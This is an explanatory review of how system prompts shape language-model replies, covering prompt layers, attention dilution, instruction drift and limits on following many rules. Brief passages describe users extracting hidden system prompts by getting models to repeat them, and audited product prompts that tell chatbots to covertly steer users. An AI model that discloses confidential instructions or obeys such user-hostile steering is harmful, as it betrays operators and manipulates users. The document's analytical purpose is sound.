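# Long system prompts and metacognitive prompting: how written instructions shape what language models do

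## What system prompts contain and who writes them

A system prompt is a block of standing instructions that a language model receives before a conversation starts. The model's developer, or a company that builds a product on the model, writes it, and it applies to every conversation in that product. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 88 commercial AI products, describes it as the main way developers turn a general-purpose model into a particular product, such as a coding assistant or a companion chatbot. Users normally never see the system prompt. They type the user message, which mostly concerns the task at hand. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) illustrates the difference with a system prompt that forbids copyrighted content and a user who asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi. The model should follow the system prompt and decline the request.

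### How the instructions reach the model

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. It takes a sequence of tokens, computes how likely each possible next token is, adds one, and repeats. Developers first train it to do this on an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. After a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since its training text contains both patterns. Developers then train it further on example conversations, and usually reward it for replies that people or other models rate highly. After that, the most likely continuation of a request is a reply that carries it out. Many current models, called reasoning models, also go through training that rewards correct solutions to hard problems, after which they produce a long chain of thought (reasoning written out before the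 answer) without being asked.

A chat model is still a text predictor, so software has to turn the conversation into a single text. It does this with a chat template, a formatting rule that joins the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, using special marker tokens to show who is speaking. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, gives an example in which the system prompt asks for a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template produces a marker for the system role, the pirate instruction, a marker for the user, the question, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then writes its reply, explaining in pirate talk that helicopters are not food. Without the last marker, it might have continued the user's message instead.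 Models learn these markers in training, and even two models built from the same base, Mistral-7B, use different ones. Either model would perform far worse with the wrong markers.

The model therefore reads the system prompt in the same sequence as everything else, usually at the front, and has learned to treat text in that position as instructions. The context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, has to hold the system prompt, the conversation so far, any documents and, as Claude's developer Anthropic notes in *Context windows*, the reply itself. Anthropic lists a window of one million tokens for *Claude Fable 5*, a model it released in June 2026.

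### The layers of standing text

The text a model reads before the first user message is rarely one document by one author. In a chat product, the company's core prompt comes first. Anthropic publishes the core prompts of its Claude apps in dated versions that go back to July 2024. The company explains in the index to them, *System Prompts*, that they supply current information, such as the date, and encourage certain habits. Updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. A firm that builds a customer service bot on Claude writes its own system prompt, so the bot may lack habits that people know from the Claude app.

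Blocks for tools and features follow the core prompt. A model that can search the web needs a description of the search tool and how to call it, and a model with a memory needs rules about what to keep. Simon Willison, a programmer who archives Anthropic's published prompts, noticed that the one for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations (Willison, 2026, *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*). When he asked the model about the tool, it still produced detailed rules: try to redirect the conversation several times, give a clear warning, and only then end the chat. According to its answer, the rules came from blocks that follow the core prompt and depend on which features are on, such as memory, past chats, web search and file creation. Willison concluded that Anthropic leaves crucial portions of its prompts unpublished.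 He found no published prompts at all for the coding agent Claude Code or the office agent Claude Cowork.

Extracted prompts are better evidence than a model's account of its own prompt, which the model may have invented. Users get models to repeat their instructions and post the results in public collections. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) used these collections in *Configuration, Not Conscience* to assemble 407 prompts from 62 vendors, and could match five extracted Claude prompts with the published versions. For Claude Fable 5, the published text has 2,677 words and the extracted text has 17,501, and 88 percent of the published text's five-word sequences recur verbatim in the extracted one. Across the five pairs, safety policy averaged 34.5 percent of the words in the published prompts and 8.9 percent in the extracted ones, while material on tools averaged 17.1 and 57.2 percent.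 Someone who read only the published versions would overestimate how much of the extracted prompts is about safety. The match was poor for one of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 38 percent, and the researchers could not verify that the extracted files are complete.

Some of the unpublished rules matter to users. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) quotes one from the extracted text, in which Anthropic classes a person's salary and savings as sensitive financial details but lets the model store how much rent the person pays.

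Users add their own layers of instructions. In a chat product, they can save standing instructions, called custom instructions, which OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes as what ChatGPT should know about the user and how it should respond. Programmers keep instruction files in their projects, under names such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and a coding agent reads them when it starts work. Software can also write instructions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* describe a command that generates a first draft of an AGENTS.md file, and other software inserts text during a conversation. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published core prompt of another Anthropic model, lists six kinds of automatic reminder, including a note that Anthropic appends to the user's message to help the model keep its instructions in long conversations. When the layers conflict, the company's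 text generally ranks above the user's.

### How long the texts are

*The System Prompt Architecture Behind Anthropic's "Mythos" Tier*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, reports that the extracted Fable 5 prompt is 120 kilobytes, or about 120,000 characters, and contains 22 tool definitions. Ordinary users have far less room for instructions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives a limit of 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others. The higher limit dates from July 2026, according to sfeilden's *Custom Instructions Should Be Managed Like Mission-Critical Prompts*. Before the change, the blogger Nottingham called the 1,500-character box "a bit wimpy" and preferred the instructions field of a ChatGPT project folder, which took 8,000 characters.

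| Text | Who writes it | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, extracted prompt | Anthropic | 17,501 words | Patsakis and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5, published core prompt | Anthropic | 2,677 words | Patsakis and colleagues |
| App builders, average | Product companies | 7,153 words | Patsakis and colleagues |
| Chat assistants, average | Mostly model developers | 5,630 words | Patsakis and colleagues |
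| Coding agents, average | Model developers and product companies | 3,878 words | Patsakis and colleagues |
| Single-purpose custom chatbots, average | Mostly individual users | 2,841 characters | Neumann and colleagues |
| ChatGPT project instructions, limit | Users | 8,000 characters | Nottingham |
| ChatGPT custom instructions, limit | Users | 1,500 or 5,000 characters | OpenAI |

The full Fable 5 prompt is thus about 80 times as long as the custom instructions that a free ChatGPT user can save, and 15 times as long as the instructions for a project folder. At roughly four characters per token, it comes to about 30,000 tokens. That is 3 percent of the model's million-token window, so space does not limit the length of a system prompt in a current model.

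Prompt lengths vary widely around these averages. Among chat assistants, the standard deviation is 7,114 words, which is larger than the mean, so there is hardly a typical prompt. Prompts have generally grown longer. In the products that Lin and colleagues audited, the average length rose from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to over 30,000 in 2025. At least one product's prompt has since been shortened, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*.

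### What the words are for

Neumann and colleagues found seven topics in 1,309 prompts, including the AI's role, its communication style, safety, and the technical conditions of its deployment. Long general-purpose prompts and short single-purpose ones covered the same seven. Sorting a prompt's sentences by what they require of the model is more helpful for understanding how the prompt works. Sorted this way, a long prompt contains about six kinds of material.

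Some sentences state facts that the model could not otherwise have. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026 and restored it on July 1. Claude Opus 5's training data ends before these events, so Anthropic describes them in that model's prompt. Other sentences assign a role, as the pirate instruction does. In the prompts that Neumann and colleagues examined, role text made up over 40 percent of the passages in single-purpose prompts and somewhat more than 25 percent in general-purpose ones.

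Style rules govern wording and layout, and can be very narrow. For example, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" because they come across as disingenuous. Prohibitions rule out a kind of content, such as malicious code, which Claude must not write or explain even for teaching. Procedures are longer because they have conditions and steps. When someone asks about over-the-counter medicine for a child without giving the child's age or weight, Claude should ask for both, then look up the product's label if it can search the web. If it can't, it should not give a dose from memory.

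The sixth kind concerns how the model thinks. A 2025 Claude prompt quoted by Willison (2025) has the model count letters by assigning a number to each before it answers. It also has the model copy out every premise of a classic puzzle, in case the puzzle is a new variant. Users write such lines too. Nottingham adapted another user's prompt with the line "Use Bayes' Theorem in your CoT, but not your response". CoT stands for chain of thought, and Bayes' theorem is the rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

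System prompts contain more text about tools than about the subjects that draw public attention. Patsakis and colleagues ran a simple keyword classifier over their 407 prompts, and it assigned 58 percent of the words to tools and protocols, 12.4 percent to formatting and style, 5.4 percent to safety policy and 2.9 percent to identity. Among lines with emphatic markers such as NEVER or IMPORTANT, 639 concerned tools and 56 concerned harmful content. The classifier is rough (it got 35 of 48 test passages right), and word count is a poor measure of importance, since a tool needs paragraphs of description and a ban may need one sentence. The classifier also has no category for instructions about thinking, so their share is unknown.

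Prompts also differ in whose interests they serve. Lin and colleagues looked for instructions that protect users and instructions that work against them. Of the 88 products, 87 had at least one protective instruction and 34 had at least one harmful one, often in the same prompt. One chatbot was instructed to "cleverly steer the conversation in a new direction without the user asking". The researchers counted an instruction as harmful only when three experts all agreed, so 34 is probably low for this sample. The sample came from collections of leaked and disclosed prompts, so it may not represent products in general.

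### Metacognition

Psychologists call thinking about one's own thinking metacognition. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research on humans, describing metacognition as a loop of monitoring and control. Monitoring is assessing one's own thinking, such as how sure one is or whether an approach is working. Control is acting on that assessment, such as by changing strategy or spending more effort. A student who notices that they haven't understood a chapter and rereads it has done both. A student who rereads every chapter twice out of habit has shown a kind of control, but the habit doesn't depend on any judgement about what they have understood.

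Metacognitive prompting means instructions that tell a model to plan, question, check or rate its own reasoning. Some of these instructions fit the psychological definition of metacognition better than others. The counting rule from 2025 and the line about Bayes' theorem fix a strategy in advance and require no self-assessment. Two passages in the Opus 5 prompt come closer to the definition, because both presuppose that the model can detect something about its own processing and act on it. In the first, Anthropic asks Claude to admit when it is not certain that something it recalls is true, and to suggest a web search. In the second, which is part of the child safety rules, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse if it notices itself "mentally reframing a request" to make it acceptable.

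Research on language models often uses the word "metacognition" loosely. Liu and colleagues found no agreed definition and report that many papers apply the term to any reflection on an output followed by revision. In one framework they describe, "meta-reasoning" means instructing a model to judge whether a solution is correct, find the faulty steps and explain them. Fleig-Goldstein sets a stricter test for what he calls "meta-reflection", requiring the model to visibly change its strategy when a task's constraints change and the old strategy would have led to a worse result. A model told to reflect will usually write something that reads like reflection, which is enough for a reflective prompt to succeed under the loose usage, but the stricter test also requires the reflection to affect what the model does next.

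## How prompt text acts on a reply, and why its hold weakens

A language model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on the text in its context window. A system prompt changes the text but, unlike further training, leaves the weights as they were, so the next conversation starts from the same weights.

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the system prompt, the user's messages and the reply so far. An instruction in the prompt can therefore affect every token, but nothing in the model checks the finished reply against it. A line such as "answer only in French" can make a French reply very likely but cannot guarantee one.

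### One reply with and without an instruction

Suppose a user asks in English what a tourist should do in London, with no system prompt. The model first computes probabilities for the opening token of its reply. English openings such as "London" or "Start" might together get 99 percent and French openings well under 1 percent (these numbers are invented), because answers in the training text are mostly in the language of the question.

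Adding the system prompt "Answer only in French" leaves the weights unchanged but puts a few more words in the sequence. Because the model's training included many conversations in which the reply followed such instructions, the probability of a French opening might rise to 98 percent. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, say "À", adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. "Londres" is now very likely, partly because of the instruction and partly because English words rarely follow "À". After twenty French words, the next word would probably be French even if someone deleted the instruction.

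So the instruction affects later tokens by two routes. The direct route is through the system prompt, which stays in the context window and which the model takes into account for every token. The indirect route is through the reply so far, which already shows the instruction's effect. Some rules benefit much more from the indirect route than others. When the instruction is to reply in French, each French sentence makes another more likely. But a rule against recommending a competitor's product doesn't affect the text until a user asks about competitors, perhaps forty messages later, and by then only the direct route can enforce it.

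### Content and length

A prompt might change a model's behaviour through what it asks for, or simply by adding more instruction text. Liu, Qian and colleagues separated these two effects in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), using a test of tool calling, in which a model has to call software functions correctly over several turns. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, four versions of the system prompt.

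| System prompt | Average input length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 228 tokens | 22.9 |
| Default, written twice | 452 tokens | 23.6 |
| Stronger, with two added instructions | 302 tokens | 36.0 |
| Stronger, with all four added instructions | 448 tokens | 37.5 |

Writing the prompt twice barely changed the score, while adding two new instructions raised it by 13 points with a prompt only 74 tokens longer than the default. The first instruction tells the model to stop and summarise once a tool call has done what the user wanted, and to ask for any necessary information missing from the request. The second tells it to check each tool's description, required fields and data types before calling it. Two further instructions, on splitting up complex requests and recovering from errors, added another 1.5 points. Each score comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same model can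 differ by about 3 points, so only the jump from 22.9 to 36.0 is clearly larger than that variation.

Differences in output format may account for part of the gain. The default prompt requires function calls in a bracketed list and bans all other text, whereas the full stronger prompt requires a different format and allows a plain-text summary. But the duplicated prompt had the same format as the default and twice its length, and its results give no sign that length alone helps.

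### Attention as a weighted average

The direct route runs through attention, the operation by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. For the current position, the model computes a score *s* for each token so far, which expresses how relevant that token is. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token *j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ))

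Each token also has a list of numbers that represents its content. The model multiplies each list by its token's weight and adds the results to get a weighted average of the whole context's content. It does this in a stack of layers, each with parallel units called heads.

Attention weights add up to 1, so every new token takes some weight from the others. In the simplest case, where all tokens have equal scores, a prompt of *P* tokens followed by *t* tokens of conversation gets *P* / (*P* + *t*) of the attention. A 2,000-token prompt gets half the attention after 2,000 tokens of conversation, and 5 percent after 38,000.

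Training can teach a model to give system prompts extra weight. If each prompt token gets *k* times the weight of a conversation token, a prompt of *P* tokens has a share of *kP* / (*kP* + *t*) of the total weight after *t* tokens of conversation.

| Conversation after a 2,000-token prompt | Equal weights | Prompt tokens weigh 4 times as much | Prompt tokens weigh 19 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
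| 2,000 tokens | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 8,000 tokens | 20% | 50% | 83% |
| 38,000 tokens | 5% | 17% | 50% |

A fixed extra weight delays the decline but does not stop it. *k* would have to grow in proportion to the conversation's length to keep the prompt's share at one half.

Lengthening the prompt does not solve the problem either, because the prompt's larger share of attention is spread over more text. If every token gets equal attention, a 20-token rule in the 2,000-token prompt gets 0.05 percent of the total after 38,000 tokens of conversation. In a 30,000-token prompt, about the length of the extracted Claude Fable 5 prompt, the same rule gets 0.03 percent after the same conversation.

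The arithmetic shows a steady pressure against the prompt that a model has to counteract somehow, but it doesn't estimate how likely a model is to obey. Real weights are far from equal, and a head can put nearly all its weight on one relevant sentence out of thousands. Position matters too, and *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) cites earlier findings that models use information in the middle of a long input less well than information near its beginning or end, which favours a prompt at the front. The calculation also covers only one head in one layer and leaves out the indirect route through the generated text. In a full model, later tokens absorb information from the prompt and pass it on.

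### Instruction drift

The first careful measurements of how a system prompt's hold fades used models from 2023. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One prompt might require French and the other a joyful tone. At each round they replaced the incoming message with a probe question, and a short program scored the answer, for instance by computing the probability that the text was French. They averaged the scores over 200 conversations of eight rounds. LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow its partner's, which it could pick up only from the partner's messages. GPT-3.5 drifted as well.

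Li and colleagues then tracked how much attention one head of a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, gave to the system prompt. The share stayed roughly flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next, whereas equal weights on all tokens would have made it fall smoothly with every token. They suggest this is because the model's own words stay close to what the context already contains, while the other speaker's words introduce new material. Attention to the prompt and the model's adherence to it declined together, but the evidence leaves open whether one caused the other.

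### The no-hair theorem

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) examines how much a language model keeps of its prompt. The title refers to the no-hair theorem in general relativity, which states that a black hole keeps only a few properties of the matter that formed it, such as its mass. Xiang gives a model two different prompts, follows both with exactly the same text, and compares the hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes at each position. Because the later text is identical, any difference that remains must come from the prompts.

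Xiang proved that after *t* tokens this difference is at most

*C* · *P* · (*L* + ln *t*)^(*L*−1) / *t*

where *P* is the length of the longer prompt, *L* is the number of layers, and *C* depends on the model but not on *P* or *t*. The division by *t* is the dilution from the arithmetic above. The logarithm allows for relay, in which tokens after the prompt absorb some of its information and later tokens read it from them. Each layer after the first permits one more relay step, and each step adds at most one logarithmic factor. In the long run *t* outgrows any power of its logarithm, so the difference shrinks towards zero. Two models that have read the same long text after different prompts will then give nearly the same probabilities for the next token.

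The theorem has two conditions. First, attention scores must stay within a fixed range however long the text becomes, which the standard design guarantees by rescaling the numbers entering each layer. Second, those numbers must not shrink to zero before they are rescaled. Xiang found that the second condition held on sequences of about a thousand tokens but did not prove it in general. The proof does not cover models that attend only to a window of recent tokens.

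A larger limitation is that the bound becomes informative only when *t* is far larger than *P* times the ratio of the largest attention weight to the smallest. In the early layers of a trained model with 160 million parameters, that ratio was typically more than ten million. At that ratio, a 2,000-token prompt would require more than 20 billion tokens, while current context windows hold about one million. The theorem describes the eventual shape of the decline, but it cannot be used to predict how much of a system prompt's effect survives a real conversation.

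In measurements on trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, over texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the difference between the effects of two prompts beyond the first layers fell roughly as *t* to the power of −0.55 to −0.7, where *t* is the length of the text. Ten times as much text cut the difference to between 20 and 28 percent of its earlier size. The rate was about the same for prompts that differed in one word and for prompts that had nothing in common. Attention weights predicted this decline badly, since tokens such as the first one in a sequence receive a lot of weight but contribute no information specific to the prompt. This weakens the case that Li and colleagues made from attention weights, but not their finding that obedience to the prompt declines.

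To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang raised the attention scores of prompt tokens by a bonus that grew with the length of the text. At full strength, the bonus would multiply the weight of each prompt token by 20 in the 40,000-token example, enough to restore the prompt's share to about half. In the 160-million-parameter model, the full-strength bonus removed most of the fading but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16 percent. A half-strength bonus raised perplexity by 2.6 percent and slowed the fading less.

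Xiang then told two small chat models to answer only in French and had them generate 2,048 tokens. For the model with 0.5 billion parameters, the half-strength bonus raised the share of replies entirely in French from 31 to 94 percent. For the model with 1.5 billion, bonuses of various strengths raised it from 84 to between 94 and 100 percent. A constant bonus of the same average size worked as well for the larger model, so the improvement came from the extra attention to the instruction, not from increasing the bonus over time.

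As a side effect of the extra attention, the 1.5-billion-parameter model talked about the instruction in the second half of 56 to 69 percent of its replies, up from 19 percent. Much of this was filler, because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended. In a more natural test, with eight turns and a user writing in English, the model replied in French throughout 78 percent of conversations without a bonus and 91 percent with the best setting. With 32 conversations per condition, the difference is about four conversations, which could be chance. Late replies in this test did not talk about the instruction more than usual.

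Another experiment supports the distinction between the two routes. Xiang let small models write freely after different prompts, then trained a simple classifier to identify the prompt from the text alone. After 512 tokens, the classifier could still identify the prompt's language with 81 to 84 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. The language lasted because each French sentence made the next one likely to be French too. Some texts still switched language partway, and those from a Chinese-built model switched mostly to Chinese.

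### Whether large current models show the same fading

The models in Xiang's tests are hundreds of times smaller than those in commercial products, and most of the decay measurements used models not trained on dialogue. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten larger models, all among the leading ones of late 2025, in long conversations with simulated users whose demands on format, length or tone changed from turn to turn. A conversation ended after three failed turns in a row. On average, GPT-5 lasted 19 turns and met every demand in 14 of them, while Llama 4 Maverick met every demand in about 4 turns. These results do not isolate fading, because the demands also change and accumulate, and having to obey many rules at once is a separate cause of failure.

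The same benchmark compares results with and without a system prompt that outlines the task. Robustness here is the share of turns in which a reply met every demand, averaged over dialogues.

| Model | With system prompt | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.5% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.3% | 43.3% |
| Llama 4 | 35.7% | 37.5% |

With only 50 dialogues per condition, the differences for DeepSeek and Llama may be due to chance. For Gemini, the prompt also extended the average conversation from 11 turns to nearly 16. A general prompt at the start can therefore help in a fairly long conversation, at least for a strong model. Averages over whole dialogues cannot show whether its effect weakened as the conversation went on.

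*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2026 more directly. It told GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B to play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, all four models rated the latest stretch for 18 symptoms, giving a total score between 0 and 54. When the researchers did nothing to maintain the role, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. This suggests that a prompt's hold weakens sharply even in large recent models, at least when the prompt assigns a role.

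Some of that decline may have other causes. The score counts symptoms visible in a short stretch of conversation, and the model may have fewer chances to show them when the chat moves on to other subjects. The role also conflicts with the agreeable manner these models learn in training. Neither problem applies to a rule such as "answer in French", so compliance with it may not fall as much.

A model can still have access to the prompt after the prompt's influence on its behaviour has faded. Leins and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models' spontaneous behaviour drifted from their role, but the models still answered in line with it when asked about it directly. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* separates recall from compliance because a model can repeat a constraint correctly and still break it in its output, so asking a chatbot whether it remembers its instructions is a poor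 test of whether it will follow them.

Studies disagree on whether the decline continues. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in rewriting tasks and in a realistic multi-turn benchmark, whereas the role in the ADHD study was still fading at the last message. Leins and colleagues suggest a plausible reason, which they did not test. In a conversation about a task, the user's requests keep restating the goal, but nothing the friend says restates the student's role. Programmers' blogs describe a sharper decline between turns 5 and 20, but according to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), that curve comes from an illustrative example.

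### What repeating an instruction does

Anthropic adds automatic reminders to long conversations on the assumption that repetition helps. Leins and colleagues tested several forms of repetition. Compared with doing nothing, restating the full role slowed the later decline by 35 to 38 percent, and a two-sentence reminder to follow the system prompt slowed it by 22 to 27 percent, but neither stopped it. With three scheduled restatements, the final score was 13.2 instead of 7.6.

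The effect was also brief. With restatements on the fixed schedule, the score on average rose by 0.8 points across intervals that contained one and fell by 5.2 across those that did not. This is partly because the researchers inserted each restatement for a single reply and then removed it from the context. The effect might last longer if the restatement stayed there.

A two-sentence reminder helps even though it adds almost nothing to the number of tokens. This suggests that a recent instruction influences the reply far more than it would if all tokens had equal weight, perhaps because it directs attention back to the original prompt.

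The most effective method was a correction tailored to the conversation. A separate model compared recent behaviour with the role and wrote two to four sentences on what to change. These corrections slowed the decline by 87 percent. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because the correcting model received the ratings for the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score. The result still suggests that pointing out the specific lapse works better than repeating the whole text.

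*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes software that stores a user's standing instructions separately and repeats them with each input. In the paper's example, the user asks that every reply begin with the letter "r". The ordinary model complied in turn 1 but not in turns 4 or 10. The version with stored instructions also failed in turn 4 but complied again in turn 10. This shows that a model can resume following an instruction after a lapse, but a single example can't show how often the method works.

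Li and colleagues found that repeating the prompt worked best late in a conversation, but it used up much of their model's small context window, and the more often they repeated the prompt, the worse the model did on a general knowledge test. The space that repetition takes up is less of a problem for models with large windows.

Repetition can also help before any fading has begun. When a model reads a prompt, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the first sentence is processed without the last. If the whole prompt appears twice, every token in the second copy can draw on the complete first copy. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that when models answered without a chain of thought, repetition improved results in 47 of 70 tests and worsened none. It also reports that the effect was neutral to slightly positive with reasoning switched on, and notes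 that reasoning models often restate the request on their own. Qwen3-4B reasons before it answers, which may be why duplicating its system prompt in the tool-calling test made so little difference.

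## How many instructions a model can follow at once

An instruction that has not faded still competes with every other instruction that applies to the same reply. Published limits on how many instructions a model can follow at once range from about six to about five thousand. The range is wide because researchers score replies in two ways and use rules of very different difficulty.

Per-instruction accuracy is the share of instructions that a model obeys across all its replies. The perfect-response rate is the share of replies that obey every instruction. If a model writes ten replies under ten instructions and breaks one instruction in each reply, its per-instruction accuracy is 90 percent and its perfect-response rate is zero.

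### Three measurements

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced IFScale, a test of per-instruction accuracy. They gave 20 models lists of 10 to 500 words, drawn from a pool of 500 business terms, and asked for a business report that contained every word on the list. A program searched each report for the exact words, so "accountable" did not count for "accountability". If a model returned a bare list, a refusal or an incoherent text, the researchers tried again.

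| Model | 10 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 94.4% | 77.2% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

The best reasoning models stayed almost perfect up to a threshold and then declined. Other models, such as GPT-4.1, declined steadily, while GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout lost most of their accuracy early and then levelled off.

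Newer models do far better. Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI systems, reran the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). It started with three of the original models and got similar curves. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000 words. DeepSeek V4 Pro started omitting words when asked to include about 750, and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words at 5,000. GPT 5.5 included 99 percent of the words at counts up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000.

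The gain at 500 words is reliable because Arize kept the original prompt and vocabulary at that length. The figures for longer lists are less certain. All of Arize's results for GPT 5.5 come from 92 calls, some of them trial runs, and in May 2026 the company was still planning a formal paper.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, found a much lower limit. He asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules. Five rules appeared in every prompt: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule, and the table gives the perfect-response rate over 160 essays per cell.

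| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 and 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

### Why these results are compatible

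Much of the gap comes from the scoring. A report that includes 99 percent of 5,000 required words is missing 50, so it would fail Eliav's test. An essay that breaks one or two of 80 rules would score about 98 percent on IFScale.

The rules also differ in difficulty, as another test of GPT-5.5 shows. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026), listed at the machine learning conference ICML, tested 15 models on writing short essays under 1 to 12 rules, drawn from 36 kinds. GPT-5.5 did best, but with seven rules, fewer than half of its essays followed every rule. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer. GPT-5.5's per-instruction accuracy also reached only 80 percent, so scoring cannot fully explain the difference between the two tests.

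Including a word is one of the easiest instructions to follow. The word can go almost anywhere, and nothing the model writes after it can break the rule. To meet a paragraph count, the model has to keep track until the end. In Vasileva's tests, models met a paragraph count every time when it was the only rule, but 40 percent of the time on average across all prompts that contained it. For a banned word, the figures were 98 and 90 percent. With each added rule, rules about structure lost about twice as much of their original success rate as rules about words.

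In the conference abstract, which is based on an earlier run with 14 models and 30 kinds of rule, the rules that fail fastest are those about relations between things rather than structure. In both versions, rules about words hold up best.

### Whether a short essay can satisfy 80 rules

If no essay could satisfy all the rules, a perfect-response rate of zero would be little evidence about the models. Kutomanov (2026) raises a related objection in *Instruction Capacity* to most tests of this kind, including IFScale and Eliav's. When all the rules apply to one text, each new rule leaves fewer ways to satisfy the others. The task itself gets harder as the list grows, and we can't tell from the score how much of the effect comes from that added difficulty and how much from the model's own limit.

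Suppose the essay is 300 words long and half of the word rules require a word. With 80 rules, about every eighth word would be required, and with 160 rules, about every fourth. The banned words add little difficulty. Writing at these densities is awkward but possible. In IFScale, o3 wrote about 1,500 tokens for 500 required words, so roughly every third word was on the list. o3's reports became less coherent, but Grok 3's were about as short and stayed coherent.

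In Eliav's results, three essays by Gemini 3.5 Flash (1.9 percent) and one by Qwen 27B (0.6 percent) obeyed all 80 rules. At least some of the 80-rule lists could therefore be satisfied, and the other models' scores of zero reflect real failures. No essay obeyed every rule when there were 120 or 160, so the results do not show whether those lists could be satisfied.

Kutomanov designed a test without this problem. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another. Every rule applies to different words and has one right outcome, so following one rule never makes another harder to follow. GPT-4o mini made 95 percent of the replacements correctly with about 37 or 38 rules. When every word in the text needed replacing, it reached that accuracy with only 18 or 19 rules.

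In IFScale, the same model's accuracy was already at 94 percent with 10 required words and fell to 66 percent with 50. The two tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that much of the decline comes from having to fit the words into one coherent report. Accuracy also falls when the rules are independent, so the model itself is limited in how many instructions it can follow.

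### The arithmetic of many rules

If a model obeys each of *n* rules with probability *p*, and its failures are independent, it obeys all of them with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Chance of obeying each rule | 10 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 45% | 20% |
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 2% | 0.03% |

If a model obeys each of 80 rules 99 percent of the time, and its failures are independent, it will obey all 80 in only 45 percent of its replies. A model can therefore follow individual rules very reliably and still have a low rate of perfect responses.

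Real models do worse than this. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a perfect essay 93.8 percent of the time with 10 rules. If only the number of rules changed, it should manage 0.938⁴, or 77 percent, with 40, but Eliav observed 23.8 percent. The true gap is probably larger, because the five fixed rules are harder than the word rules and make up half of the list at 10 rules but only an eighth at 40. The average rule therefore gets easier as the list grows, which should have pushed the result above 77 percent.

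The prediction assumes that the model's failures on different rules are independent and that each rule's success rate stays the same when more rules are added. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested these assumptions separately in *When Instructions Multiply*. They gave models up to ten compatible rules for a writing task, such as a required keyword or a ban on commas. According to figures that Kutomanov takes from their data, GPT-4o obeyed a rule 94 percent of the time when it was alone and 85 percent when nine others accompanied it. If failures are independent, the model should follow all ten rules in 54 percent of responses at the first rate and 20 percent at the second. It actually did so in 21 percent.

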